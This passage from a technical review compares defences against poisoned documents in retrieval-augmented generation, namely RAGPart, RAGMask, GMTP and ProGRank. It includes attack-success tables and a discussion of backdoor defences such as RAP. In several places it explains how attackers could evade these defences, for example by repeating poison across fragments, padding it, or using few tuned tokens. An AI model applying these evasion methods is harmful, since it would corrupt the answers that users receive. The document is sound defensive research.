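Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that voting for p documents is also weaker than voting for one. A malicious document can get into the prompt without coming first in any list or appearing in most of them. Suppose that p = 5 and that four genuine documents appear in all ten lists, which leaves one place in each list. If a malicious document takes three of those places and seven different genuine documents take one each, the malicious document comes fifth and gets into the prompt with only 30% of the lists. The condition rules this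 out by assuming that the lists agree when there is no attack. Real lists will agree less often, especially when a document covers several subjects. Setting p = 1 would restore something like the original guarantee, but Pathmanathan and colleagues advise against it because the system would miss too many golden documents.

Even a proper certificate for this kind of vote makes a weaker claim than RAGPart's condition. *PORE* (2023) describes a recommender system that trains many smaller recommenders on random subsets of users and has them vote on a list of items. Its proof guarantees only that a minimum number of the recommended items will come from a given set, however the fake users behave. The equivalent for RAG would be a guarantee that, for example, at least three of five retrieved passages are genuine.

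The most serious weakness is the limit on f. In the earlier defences, the attacker has to do more work for every extra bad voter, by getting another image into the training set or taking over another agent. Someone who writes a whole document can poison a third fragment, or all five, with no extra effort, and is limited only by the need to leave some room for the message. Four of the 21 defence evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed already used poison that repeats the same false text between two and ten times. If a document consisted of one poisoned passage repeated five times, every fragment would contain the poison and averaging would not dilute it.

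### Measured attack success

RAGPart performs better in the experiments than the conditions would suggest. The table shows the retrieval attack success rate without a defence and with RAGPart at N = 5 and k = 3.

| Collection and attack | Contriever | ANCE | Multilingual E5 | GTE Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, HotFlip | 87% → 0% | 61% → 1% | 18% → 0% | 10% → 0% |
| NQ, HotFlip scattered | 85% → 4% | 45% → 0% | 15% → 8% | 16% → 1% |
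| NQ, query inserted | 78% → 3% | 68% → 0% | 73% → 0% | 63% → 2% |
| NQ, AdvRAGgen | 91% → 6% | 79% → 3% | 81% → 7% | 70% → 5% |
| FiQA, HotFlip | 95% → 0% | 78% → 0% | 21% → 1% | 20% → 0% |
| FiQA, HotFlip scattered | 92% → 6% | 67% → 1% | 26% → 0% | 28% → 2% |
| FiQA, query inserted | 85% → 1% | 65% → 0% | 45% → 0% | 58% → 1% |
| FiQA, AdvRAGgen | 94% → 11% | 86% → 4% | 95% → 14% | 83% → 6% |

Pathmanathan and colleagues report the FiQA figures for this setting twice, and the two versions differ by up to four points, so differences of a few points mean little here.

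HotFlip did badly against Multilingual E5 and GTE Large even without a defence, so those results are weak evidence of RAGPart's effectiveness. The smaller test with the longer HotFlip search is more informative because the attack had a 90% success rate against Multilingual E5 without a defence. RAGPart with k = 3 cut that rate to 0%.

The conditions cannot explain these results. Scattered HotFlip tokens can fall in every fragment, and AdvRAGgen rewords the entire document, so f may be as high as 5. When f is 5, the condition fails for every k above 1, yet RAGPart stopped most of these attacks. This is probably because the attacker tuned the poison to work as part of the whole document, and splitting the document made it less effective. If so, the results depend on the attacker not expecting the split. None of the four attacks was designed to make each fragment score well by itself, for instance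 by putting a copy of the query in every fifth of the document.

### Joined text, and stricter voting

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried a stricter way to combine the lists, called intersection, which keeps only the documents that appear in all of them. If there are none, the system picks p documents at random from all the lists together. These are the FiQA results for Multilingual E5 under AdvRAGgen, with N = 5 and k = 3:

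| Method | SR without an attack | Retrieval attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79% | 95% |
| Joined text, majority vote | 74% | 66% |
| Joined text, intersection | 48% | 33% |
| RAGPart, majority vote | 60% | 14% |
| RAGPart, intersection | 32% | 6% |

RAGPart with a majority vote beats joined text with intersection on both measures with all four retrievers. Joined text with a majority vote keeps the most golden documents but provides little defence, since AdvRAGgen still succeeded on 57% to 77% of queries, depending on the retriever. Intersection can return fewer than p documents, which automatically lowers both rates. Here, switching RAGPart from a majority vote to intersection lowers SR by 28 points and attack success by eight, so a majority vote is the sensible default.

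Under majority voting, joined text keeps more golden documents than RAGPart does, with an SR 9 to 16 points higher for every retriever. One table in the original paper's appendix appears to show the opposite, because its joined-text column repeats the intersection figures from another table (48% for Multilingual E5, for example) instead of giving the majority-vote figures. The paper's main text says that joined text preserves retrieval "slightly" better, which understates the gap.

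### Choosing N and k

Pathmanathan and colleagues varied both settings on FiQA, again with AdvRAGgen as the attack. Each cell gives SR without an attack, followed by the retrieval attack success rate:

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 5 | 53% / 15% | 60% / 14% | 60% / 7% | | | |
| N = 10 | 44% / 19% | 45% / 14% | 41% / 5% | 39% / 1% | | |
| N = 15 | – / 15% | 33% / 15% | 30% / 8% | 28% / 1% | 28% / 1% | |
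| N = 20 | 26% / 20% | 26% / 9% | 24% / 4% | 24% / 1% | 22% / 1% | 21% / 1% |

Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 95% of queries. The paper gives the undefended SR for this test as 74%, but the N = 5 results match the Multilingual E5 results elsewhere, where the undefended SR is 79%. The defence may therefore reduce SR on clean data by about five points more than this test suggests.

The first row shows the effects of voting and averaging separately, since k = 1 takes a vote among five single-fragment lists without averaging, while k = 5 averages all five fragments into the only possible mix and leaves nothing to vote on. Averaging alone had a higher SR than voting alone (60% vs. 53%) and lower attack success (7% vs. 15%). Combining the two at k = 3 gave the same SR as averaging alone but twice the attack success.

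This is the opposite of what the robustness condition predicts. With two poisoned fragments, the condition holds for k = 3 and fails for k = 5, where the only mix contains both poisoned fragments. It also contradicts Sun and colleagues' advice to keep k small. The dilution arithmetic fits the result better. In the earlier example, the malicious document with two boosted fragments entered three lists at k = 3. At k = 5, it scores (0.90 + 0.90 + 3 × 0.30)/5 = 0.54 and just misses the entry score, while the golden document with its other fragments on the subject scores 0.58 and gets in.

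Averaging therefore seems to contribute more to the defence than voting, at least for one retriever, one collection and one attack. The condition also implies that raising N from 5 to 10 at k = 3 should greatly reduce attack success, since the share of mixes containing both poisoned fragments falls from 30% to 7%. But measured attack success stayed at 14%, and SR fell by 15 points.

Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend a low N and a high k, and their figures support this. A larger N lowers attack success to 1% when k is large, but partly because retrieval gets worse. A system that returned random documents would also have an attack success rate near zero. At N = 20 and k = 20, only 21% of queries retrieve a golden document. N = 5 with k = 5 is a better starting point, but an operator with long documents on mixed subjects should first check how many golden documents even that setting loses.

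### Storage and computing

RAGPart's index is C(N,k) times the usual size. For the 2.7 million NQ passages, embeddings of 768 numbers at four bytes each take about 8 GB, so an index with N = 5 and k = 3 takes about 82 GB. Large values of N quickly make the index impractically large. With N = 20 and k = 10, each document has 184,756 mixes, which comes to more than ten billion vectors for FiQA, the smaller of the two collections.

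Embedding the fragments takes little extra computation, because the retriever still processes each document only once, in pieces. Joining fragments as text before embedding them takes more, because the retriever processes each fragment again in every combination that contains it. For a million documents with N = 5 and k = 3, Pathmanathan and colleagues estimate 5 × 10¹⁵ operations for RAGPart and six times as many, 3 × 10¹⁶, for joined text. The averaging adds only about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ operations.

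At query time, an exhaustive search takes about 2·n·D·C(N,k) operations, where n is the length of an embedding and D is the number of documents. For N = 5 and k = 3, that is ten times as many as without the defence. If scores are plain dot products, the score of a mix is the average of its fragments' scores, so the system can store the five fragment embeddings, compute five scores per document and average those for each mix. This halves the storage and most of the search work. It doesn't carry over directly to the approximate search methods that large collections often use, because they require the averaged vectors themselves.

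When k = N, each document has one averaged vector, so the index stays the same size and the existing search software works unchanged. The operator only has to embed the collection again in fragments.

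## Masking spans of retrieved passages and rescoring them

RAGMask checks the few passages that the retriever returns for a query, looking for any short stretch of text that accounts for too much of a passage's score. It does not change the index, whereas RAGPart changes the embedding of every document in the collection before any query is made.

### The procedure

The operator chooses three settings: the span length m, in tokens; the drop in similarity δ that counts as suspicious; and α, which sets how many extra passages the system retrieves. For each query, the system then does the following:

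1. It retrieves the αp highest-scoring passages instead of the top-p.
2. It divides each passage into spans of m tokens.
3. It replaces one span with mask tokens, which stand for missing text, embeds the passage again and recomputes its similarity to the query. It then restores the span and moves on to the next one.
4. It deletes every span whose masking lowered the score by δ or more.
5. It embeds what is left of each passage, scores it again and keeps the p highest.

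With p = 5 and α = 4, for example, 20 passages go through the test. The extra passages replace those that drop out, so α limits how many planted documents the defence can handle. If an attacker's documents fill all 20 places, the test can reorder them but can't bring in a genuine passage.

Suppose a shopper asks which kettle is quietest, and the retriever returns a boosted listing for a camping stove, a review that names the quietest kettle, and a general article about kettle noise. Masking the seller's added words lowers the listing's score from 0.80 to 0.45. Masking the review's answer lowers its score from 0.78 to 0.70. The article returns to its subject in every sentence, so no single mask lowers its score by as much as 0.01. If no other span in the listing or the review matters, and deleting a span has the same effect as masking it, the scores come out like this:

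| Passage | Original score | Largest drop | Score with δ = 0.1 | Score with δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camping stove listing | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Review with the answer | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| General article on kettle noise | 0.74 | under 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

With p = 1, the undefended system returns the stove listing. With δ = 0.1, the defended system stops the attack by deleting only the poisoned span, and it returns the review. With δ = 0.01, it also stops the attack, but it deletes the answer from the review too and returns the article, which doesn't say which kettle is quietest.

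The test detects passages whose retrieval score is concentrated in a short span, and genuine passages can have this property too. Fayyaz and colleagues split a retriever's score into the contributions of individual tokens and found that the name in the question contributes more than the answer does. In a test with 250 questions, they replaced the sentence containing the answer with one that named the same subject but didn't give the answer. The basic version of Contriever tended to score the passage higher after this change. The span that RAGMask is most likely to delete from a golden document may therefore be the one naming the subject. In an encyclopedia article this is often the opening sentence, which dense retrievers favour anyway.

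### The link to backdoor defences

The idea of changing an input and watching the output comes from work on backdoored classifiers. An attacker trains such a classifier to behave normally on most texts but to assign every text that contains a trigger, such as a rare word, to a class the attacker chose. If a spam filter had such a backdoor, a spammer could get any message past it by adding the trigger.

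*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence that adds a rare word to each text. The defender first adjusts only that word's embedding, until adding the word to clean texts lowers the probability of the protected class (say, "not spam") by a set amount, such as 0.1. In a poisoned text, the trigger has such a strong effect that the extra word barely changes this probability. The system classifies each text with and without the word, and flags the text if the probability hardly changes.

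Unlike RAP, RAGMask removes text instead of adding it, and it treats a large change as the warning sign instead of a small one. It is closer in form to ONION, an earlier defence that removes one word at a time and discards any word whose removal sharply lowers the text's perplexity. Yang and colleagues compared ONION and RAP, both backdoor defences, using thresholds that rejected about 1% of clean texts. When the trigger was a whole sentence, ONION missed 94% to 100% of the poisoned texts, while RAP missed at most 1.4%. Removing one word from a natural sentence hardly changes its perplexity. An inserted query is also a natural sentence, which is a good reason for RAGMask to mask spans instead of single words.

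Shaik, Ceron Viveros and Addluri (2022) soon bypassed RAP. In *Backdoor Attack against NLP models with Robustness-Aware Perturbation defense*, they trained the backdoored classifier to respond to extra words in poisoned texts much as it does in clean ones. This attack doesn't apply directly to retrieval, because someone who plants documents in a collection can't retrain the retriever. But they can write the documents so that masking a span has less effect.

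### Computing cost

Pathmanathan and colleagues calculate that RAGMask needs R · (l/m) · αp operations per query, where R is the number of operations needed to embed one passage and l is the passage length. With 20 passages of 100 tokens and m = 10, each passage has ten masked versions, so the retriever runs 200 times. Scoring the cleaned passages adds up to 20 more runs, which the formula leaves out. An undefended system runs the retriever once per query, on the query itself. The 200 runs can be batched, so users won't wait 200 times as long, but the operator still pays for the computing.

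RAGPart embeds the documents once, at indexing. The estimate of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations for a million documents assumes 10⁹ for each fifth of a document. At that rate, RAGMask's 200 runs on whole documents would take 10¹² operations per query, so 5,000 queries would use as much computing as RAGPart uses to embed the collection.

RAGPart also has to search its larger index for every query. For a million documents, with N = 5, k = 3 and embeddings of 512 numbers, an exhaustive search takes about 10¹⁰ operations, a hundredth of what RAGMask needs. The number of search operations grows with the collection, while the number for masking depends only on how many candidates there are, so the two would be equal at about 100 million documents. Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend RAGPart when computing power is limited, but note that RAGMask's computation is still manageable compared with that of defences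 that call the language model several times per query.

An operator could avoid most of RAGMask's embedding work by storing the embeddings of the masked passages. Under the formula, the system computes these again for every query, but they don't depend on the query. The system could compute them all in advance or save them the first time it retrieves a passage. For each query, it would then only compare the stored embeddings with the query and embed the cleaned passages, which would take at most 20 embedding runs instead of 220. With ten spans per passage, the stored embeddings would take up as much space as a RAGPart index with N = 5 and k = 3. The operator would have to fix m in advance but could change δ at any time.

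### Measured attack success

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGMask with m = 10 against the same four attacks as RAGPart. The table gives the retrieval attack success rate without a defence and with RAGMask:

| Collection and attack | Contriever | ANCE | Multilingual E5 | GTE Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, HotFlip | 87% → 7% | 61% → 4% | 18% → 1% | 10% → 1% |
| NQ, HotFlip scattered | 85% → 9% | 45% → 6% | 15% → 3% | 16% → 4% |
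| NQ, query inserted | 78% → 4% | 68% → 8% | 73% → 9% | 63% → 4% |
| NQ, AdvRAGgen | 91% → 8% | 79% → 8% | 81% → 4% | 70% → 7% |
| FiQA, HotFlip | 95% → 1% | 78% → 3% | 21% → 0% | 20% → 0% |
| FiQA, HotFlip scattered | 92% → 3% | 67% → 3% | 26% → 7% | 28% → 0% |
| FiQA, query inserted | 85% → 3% | 65% → 3% | 45% → 7% | 58% → 0% |
| FiQA, AdvRAGgen | 94% → 7% | 86% → 5% | 95% → 7% | 83% → 5% |

No attack succeeded on more than 9% of queries. In the smaller test, the longer HotFlip search reached a 90% success rate against an undefended Multilingual E5, but RAGMask kept every version of the attack at 6% or below.

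Attack success was slightly lower on average with RAGPart (N = 5, k = 3) than with RAGMask, but RAGMask kept more golden documents with all four retrievers. The clearest difference is for inserted queries, where attack success averaged about 5% with RAGMask and 1% with RAGPart. This may be partly due to how RAGMask divides passages. With spans of ten tokens, a ten-token question that starts at the sixth token lies half in one span and half in the next, so no single mask covers all of it. Overlapping spans that start every five tokens would fix this but roughly double the number of retriever runs.

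These results depend on masking the right tokens. In a test on FiQA, *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that masking ten random tokens left its planted documents as easy to retrieve as before, while masking the planted tokens made retrieval noticeably less likely.

### Choosing m and δ

Pathmanathan and colleagues varied both settings on FiQA, with AdvRAGgen as the attack. Without a defence, they report an attack success rate of 95% and an SR of 74%. Each cell gives SR without an attack, followed by the retrieval attack success rate:

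| | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 15 | m = 20 | m = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.01 | – / 11% | 66% / 7% | 65% / 5% | 66% / 6% | 66% / 6% |
| δ = 0.05 | – / 44% | 73% / 28% | 73% / 18% | 72% / 12% | 71% / 9% |
| δ = 0.1 | – / 55% | 74% / 49% | 74% / 35% | 74% / 27% | 74% / 22% |
| δ = 0.5 | – / 57% | 74% / 57% | 74% / 57% | 74% / 57% | 74% / 57% |

With m = 10, no threshold does well on both measures. At δ = 0.01 the attack succeeds on only 7% of queries, but SR falls by eight points. Raising δ to 0.1 avoids any fall in SR but lets the attack succeed on nearly half the queries. The kettle example, with its wide gap between a drop of 0.35 and one of 0.08, is therefore too optimistic for this attack. AdvRAGgen spreads its changes over the whole document, and many of its documents evidently have no ten-token span whose masking lowers the score by as much as 0.1.

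Longer spans help a good deal. With m = 25 and δ = 0.05, the attack succeeds on 9% of queries and SR falls by only three points. This is nearly as secure as m = 10 with δ = 0.01 and loses fewer than half as many golden documents. It also takes less computation, because a 100-token passage has only four spans, which means 80 masked passages per query instead of 200. A longer mask removes more of a boost that is spread across the passage, while the higher threshold spares genuine passages whose scores drop a little under every mask. These figures suggest that m = 25 with δ = 0.05 is a better starting point than the m = 10 of the main experiments, although they come from one attack on one collection.

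An operator shouldn't copy the value of δ without checking it, because retrievers score similarity on different scales. This matters most for dot products, which have no upper limit. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem with RAP. They decided what share of clean texts they were willing to reject, then used a clean validation set to find the matching threshold. For RAGMask, the operator could mask the spans of a few hundred golden documents, record the largest drop in similarity for each, and choose a δ that only 5% of them reach. The operator could then test planted documents to measure how many attacks get through at that threshold.

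### A gap in the results

The bottom row of the settings table is hard to explain. With δ = 0.5, the system deletes nothing unless masking a span lowers similarity by 0.5, and SR stays at the undefended 74%. Yet attack success is 57%, compared with 95% without the defence. If the system deletes nothing, the second round of scoring should give the same ranking as the first, and attack success should stay at 95%.

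A few large deletions are unlikely to explain the 57% figure, because longer spans should produce more of them and the figure is the same for all five span lengths. Some other difference between the two set-ups, such as a change in how the system prepares or shortens the text before rescoring it, is probably removing poisoned documents. As in the RAGPart settings test, the true undefended SR may be 79%. If so, the unexplained difference also lowers SR by five points.

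Until someone finds the cause, 57% is a safer baseline than 95% for judging what masking itself achieves. With m = 10, masking would then account for a fall of 50 points at δ = 0.01, 29 points at δ = 0.05 and only eight points at δ = 0.1. Anyone who builds RAGMask can check for the same problem by setting δ too high for any span to reach, which should make the system return the same passages as it does without the defence.

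### What the language model receives

Pathmanathan and colleagues don't make clear whether the language model gets the original passages or the versions with spans deleted. Their measurements, SR and the retrieval attack success rate, can't show which, because they only record which documents reach the top-p. In the kettle example with δ = 0.01 and p = 2, the review still reaches the top two and counts as a success. But if the model gets the version with spans deleted, the name of the quietest kettle is missing.

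Keeping the original text is usually better. Deleting the span that raised a selected document's score does little for security, since the harmful message is usually in the rest of the document. Deleting text from a golden document can remove the answer, or the name that shows what the answer refers to. Some poisoned documents will still get through in full, so *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a layered defence, follows its retrieval filter with a vote among language models from different vendors.

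### Signals repeated across spans

RAGMask masks one span at a time and leaves the rest of the passage in place. If two spans carry the same signal, either one can keep the score high when the other is masked. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe this problem in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, a paper on explaining neural network outputs. In their example, a small network adds two inputs, and its output stops rising once the sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 does not change the output, so a test that removes one input at a time would rate both as unimportant. *UOR* (2023) suggests that repetition may also explain why ONION failed against the paper's own backdoor attack, which inserted several trigger words.

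Cosine similarity levels off in a similar way. Suppose the unrelated part of a document contributes a vector of length 1 at right angles to the query's, and each copy of the query adds a vector of length 1 in the query's own direction. With c copies, the cosine is c/√(c² + 1):

| Copies of the query | Cosine | Drop when one copy is masked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.187 |
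| 3 | 0.949 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.970 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.981 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.986 | 0.006 |

With δ = 0.1, RAGMask would delete both copies from a document that contains two, but none from a document that contains three. With δ = 0.01, the attacker would need six copies to avoid deletion. Real retrievers process the whole text together rather than adding up its parts, so the exact numbers will differ. The calculation still suggests that a low δ gives some protection against repetition, which is a reason to accept a somewhat worse SR.

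The scattered version of HotFlip comes closest to testing this weakness. It beat ordinary HotFlip by two to seven points in six of the eight combinations of retriever and collection, and matched it in the other two, but it never succeeded on more than 9% of queries. That low success rate is only mildly reassuring, because the scattered tokens aren't copies of one another. HotFlip tunes them to work together, so each one probably adds its own share to the score, and masking a few still lowers it. None of the four attacks was designed to survive the loss of any one span.

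Masking spans two at a time would expose a signal that appears twice, but a passage with ten spans has 45 pairs. For 20 passages, that adds 900 retriever runs to the original 200, and a signal that appears three times would require another 2,400. An ordinary text search can find exact copies of the query with much less compute, and the system can then mask them all together. That search would miss reworded copies, and masking longer spans would catch them only where several fall close together.

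## Masking single tokens to test whether a passage was tampered with

RAGMask deletes any span that accounts for too much of a passage's score, and it may delete the answer. GMTP (Gradient-based Masked Token Probability) and ProGRank mask text only to test a passage. GMTP discards a passage that fails, while ProGRank moves it down the ranking. The language model receives the surviving passages unaltered.

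### How GMTP tests a passage

GMTP looks for tokens that have a strong influence on the similarity score and also don't fit the text around them. The second condition is meant to spare genuine passages, since a genuine passage may owe much of its score to one name, but the name usually makes sense where it stands. For each query, the system takes these steps:

1. It retrieves the top-p passages (Kim and colleagues use p = 10).
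2. For every token in a passage, it computes the gradient of the similarity score with respect to that token's input embedding. The length of this gradient shows how strongly the score would respond to a small change in the token. HotFlip uses the same gradients to choose which tokens to insert.
3. It keeps the tokens whose gradients are longer than the passage's average, up to a maximum of N = 10.
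4. It masks each of these tokens in turn and runs BERT, a small language model trained to fill in hidden words, to get the probability of the original token.
5. It averages the M = 5 lowest probabilities. This average is the passage's P-score.
6. It discards the passage if the P-score is below a threshold, and takes the next passage in the ranking instead.

Here N is a number of tokens, not a number of fragments as in RAGPart.

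The operator sets the threshold from clean data by sampling 1,000 queries with their relevant documents, averaging the documents' P-scores and multiplying the result by λ = 0.1. For the retriever DPR on NQ, the average was 0.225, so the threshold was about 0.023. An operator who has no labelled documents can use random ones. This lowered the average on NQ to 0.075, but the P-scores of poisoned and genuine passages are so far apart that GMTP still removed at least 98% of the poisoned passages in every test.

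GMTP's published pseudocode never restores a masked token before masking the next, so BERT would have to guess the last token with up to nine others missing. The description in the text reads more naturally as masking one token at a time. The two procedures give different P-scores, so operators should calibrate the threshold with the one they will run in production. GMTP also needs the retriever's gradients, so operators can't use it if they buy embeddings through an API that returns only vectors.

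### Rare words and false alarms

The five lowest probabilities separate poisoned passages from relevant ones much better than all ten do. With DPR on NQ, the ten tokens had an average probability of 9% in PoisonedRAG texts and 58% in relevant passages. For the lowest five, the averages were 0.02% and 29%. The ten usually include some ordinary words from the attacker's message, which raise the average and obscure the improbable tokens.

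Taking only the single lowest probability would go too far the other way. Genuine passages contain brand names, model numbers and technical terms that a language model can't guess, and these are often the words that make the passage relevant. The kettle example shows the effect, with invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.023:

| Passage | Five lowest probabilities | P-score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
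| Camping stove listing with a string of odd words | 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.001, 0.002 | 0.0007 | Discarded |
| Review that names the quietest kettle | 0.001, 0.01, 0.12, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.136 | Kept |
| List of kettle models and their noise levels | 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.017 | Discarded |
| Camping stove listing with one odd word | 0.0001, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.194 | Kept |

With M = 1, GMTP would discard the review because of the kettle's name. With M = 5, it would keep the review because of the three ordinary words. The list of models has no such words among its lowest five, so GMTP discards it, although the shopper would have found it useful. The last row shows the opposite error, in which GMTP keeps a poisoned passage because of its ordinary words.

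Kim and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the settings. A low M hurt retrieval, and a high M let more poison through. A large N includes more of the important words in genuine passages, so they recommend a moderate value. Raising λ removes more poison but also more relevant documents. They advise setting λ to at least 0.1. At or above that value, GMTP removed over 90% of the poison in all their tests.

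### What GMTP achieved

The experiments used three kinds of attack and 200 queries from each of three question sets. PoisonedRAG used five texts per query, each with 30 HotFlip tokens in front of a false paragraph. Phantom and AdvDecoding target any query that contains a trigger word, here "iPhone", and try to make the system refuse to answer. Phantom uses HotFlip, while AdvDecoding chooses tokens that read more naturally.

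With DPR, poisoned passages had average P-scores of 0.06% or less under every attack, compared with 14% to 34% for genuine passages. AdvDecoding produces more natural wording, and a perplexity filter missed many of its passages, but GMTP removed all of them with DPR and at least 97% with Contriever. The tokens that raise the similarity score are evidently still hard to predict even when the passage as a whole reads fairly well.

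The effect on answers was also large. These are the results for PoisonedRAG, with Llama 2 7B writing the answers:

| Retriever and question set | Answer attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| DPR, NQ | 80% → 3.5% | 59.5% → 56.5% |
| DPR, HotpotQA | 89.5% → 7.5% | 34.5% → 35.5% |
| DPR, MS MARCO | 72.5% → 4.5% | 45% → 43% |
| Contriever, NQ | 84.5% → 4.5% | 63.5% → 59.5% |
| Contriever, HotpotQA | 84.5% → 9.5% | 42% → 44.5% |
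| Contriever, MS MARCO | 69.5% → 5% | 71% → 59.5% |

With 200 queries, the three-point loss of accuracy for DPR on NQ is six questions, which could easily be chance. The loss of 11.5 points for Contriever on MS MARCO is 23 questions and harder to dismiss. Ranking quality shows the same weakness. This is Contriever's nDCG@10 with no attack under way:

| Question set | No defence | GMTP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
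| NQ | 0.488 | 0.452 | 7% |
| HotpotQA | 0.604 | 0.519 | 14% |
| MS MARCO | 0.515 | 0.386 | 25% |

The published baseline for DPR on NQ is probably wrong. The table shows GMTP improving the ranking score from 0.418 to 0.478, but the undefended score of 0.418 is identical to the score for queries with the trigger word "iPhone" added, and adding an irrelevant word generally makes retrieval worse. When both scores come from queries with the trigger, GMTP lowers DPR's score by 7% on NQ, 13% on HotpotQA and 33% on MS MARCO.

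These losses are larger than the false-positive rate would suggest. Kim and colleagues report that GMTP discards only 4% to 5% of genuine passages when there is no attack. If those passages were a random sample, ranking quality should fall by about 5%. On MS MARCO it falls by several times as much, so GMTP must be discarding a disproportionate share of relevant passages. That fits the explanation about rare words, since the name or term a user searched for is likely to have a large gradient. MS MARCO's passages come from web pages, which may also contain more product names and broken formatting than Wikipedia.

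Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a similar masked language model with different training, seems to avoid much of the loss in ranking quality. Kim and colleagues test this in an appendix. For DPR on MS MARCO queries with the trigger word, ranking quality was 0.171 without a defence, 0.114 with BERT and 0.152 with RoBERTa, while the share of poison removed stayed at 100%. The results on NQ and HotpotQA hardly changed. Kim and colleagues present this as evidence that the choice of model doesn't matter much, but RoBERTa is probably the better starting point for an operator whose documents resemble web pages.

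### Poison with few odd tokens, or none

An attacker can weaken the test by inserting fewer tokens. Kim and colleagues tried this with PoisonedRAG, again using DPR. Out of 1,000 poisoned passages planted for the NQ queries, these numbers reached the top ten:

| Tuned tokens per passage | Retrieved without a defence | Removed by GMTP | Still retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | 50% | 140 |
| 5 | 571 | 96% | 21 |
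| 10 | 678 | 99.9% | 1 |
| 30 | 773 | 100% | 0 |

The last column follows from the two before it. More tuning helps the attacker against an undefended system but hurts against GMTP, where the weakest attack gets by far the most poison into the prompt. The same happens on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, where about 118 and 76 passages with one tuned token remain, respectively. Kim and colleagues attribute these retrievals mainly to the false paragraph, which is also the part that causes the harm.

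An attacker's logical next step is to insert no tuned tokens at all. Kim and colleagues did not test GMTP on naturally written falsehoods, which they concede it may miss, or on the basic version of PoisonedRAG, which puts the question in front of the poisoned text. Kumar and Sahaym's survey lists GMTP's evaluation as one of only two, out of 21, whose poison contained neither the question nor a substitute such as repeated text or unusual length.

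GMTP would probably do badly against an inserted question such as "Which kettle is the quietest?", because a language model can often guess any one word from the others, especially if the next sentence repeats most of them. Kumar and Sahaym's results for ordinary perplexity support this. A GPT-2 filter set to reject about 1% of clean passages missed every one of PoisonedRAG's own NQ passages, with or without the question in front. GMTP's test is more focused, but it also relies on how predictable the words are.

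Kumar and Sahaym found that an attacker could get past the perplexity filter on a medical collection by padding the poison with clean prose, because the filter averages over every token. GMTP examines only the ten most influential tokens, so padding should dilute its score much less.

Padding can still make a detector's threshold unreliable. When Kumar and Sahaym padded medical poison with shuffled words, a detector they had trained went from missing none of the poison to missing 98.6%. It still scored most poisoned passages higher than most clean ones, but nearly all the poisoned passages now fell below the cut-off. They did not test GMTP with padding. GMTP's evaluation is more informative than most because it reports a false-positive rate at the threshold it uses, while 12 of the 21 evaluations in the survey report none. An operator should measure the miss rate and the false-positive rate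 again on the actual collection, with poison of several lengths.

### Masking at random in ProGRank

A HotFlip string can be fragile because the attacker tuned its tokens to work together, so losing a few may spoil the effect. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) tests for this fragility by masking random parts of a passage many times and measuring how much the retriever's response varies. The method needs no second language model.

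In each run, the system hides about 10% of the passage's tokens and switches on the encoder's dropout, which disables random units. It then computes the gradient of the similarity score with respect to a small, fixed set of the retriever's parameters in one normalisation module, whereas GMTP takes gradients with respect to the tokens. Yin and colleagues use 20 runs per passage and leave the parameters unchanged.

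Let g₁ to g_R be the gradients from R runs. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the consistency of a passage is

Rep = ‖(g₁ + … + g_R)/R‖ / √((‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_R‖²)/R),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The value is 1 if every run gives the same gradient and 0 if the gradients cancel out. The passage receives a penalty of −ln(Rep).

Suppose there are only two runs and each gradient has two numbers:

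| Passage | First run | Second run | Average | Consistency | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle review | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Camping stove listing | (1.0, 0.0) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.45 | 0.80 |

All four gradients have length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the consistency is the length of the average. For the review, this is √(0.81 + 0.09) = 0.95.

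A second penalty, dispersion risk, depends on the runs that differ most from the average. The system divides each run's distance from the average gradient by the length of that average, which gives 0.33 for the review and 2 for the listing. It converts this ratio to a stability score, e^(−4 × ratio), and takes the 10th percentile across runs, c. The raw penalty is −ln(c)/c, which the system compresses so that it can't exceed 6. The review's penalty is 2.7 and the listing's is almost exactly 6. When Yin and colleagues removed each penalty separately, removing dispersion risk did more harm.

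The final score is the cosine similarity minus w times the sum of the two penalties. The weight w is meant to concentrate the correction on passages near the top of the ranking. It equals 1/(1 + e^(μ − s)), where s is the passage's similarity and μ is a value near the top of the candidates' similarities. If μ is 0.70, the stove listing's score falls from 0.80 to about −2.8 and the review's from 0.78 to about −0.7.

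Given these figures, the new ranking may depend more on stability than on relevance, and an off-topic passage with steady gradients could rank above a relevant one. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so s and μ are never far apart and w stays close to one half. A passage whose similarity is 0.3 below μ still receives 43% of its penalty, and the penalties can be several times larger than any difference in similarity.

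One result suggests that the penalties are this powerful. On NQ and MS MARCO, about 70% of queries had no poisoned passage in the top 50 of the new ranking. Each query had only 50 genuine passages, so for those queries, all 50 must have ranked above the poisoned ones.

### When poison is unstable

Yin and colleagues explain the instability with a simple model, though they don't claim it holds for all poison. In this model, part of a passage's gradient comes from evidence spread across the text and is present in every run. The rest comes from a few fragile features, which random masking removes in a fraction ρ of runs. If the fragile part dominates, the formula gives a consistency of about √(1 − ρ).

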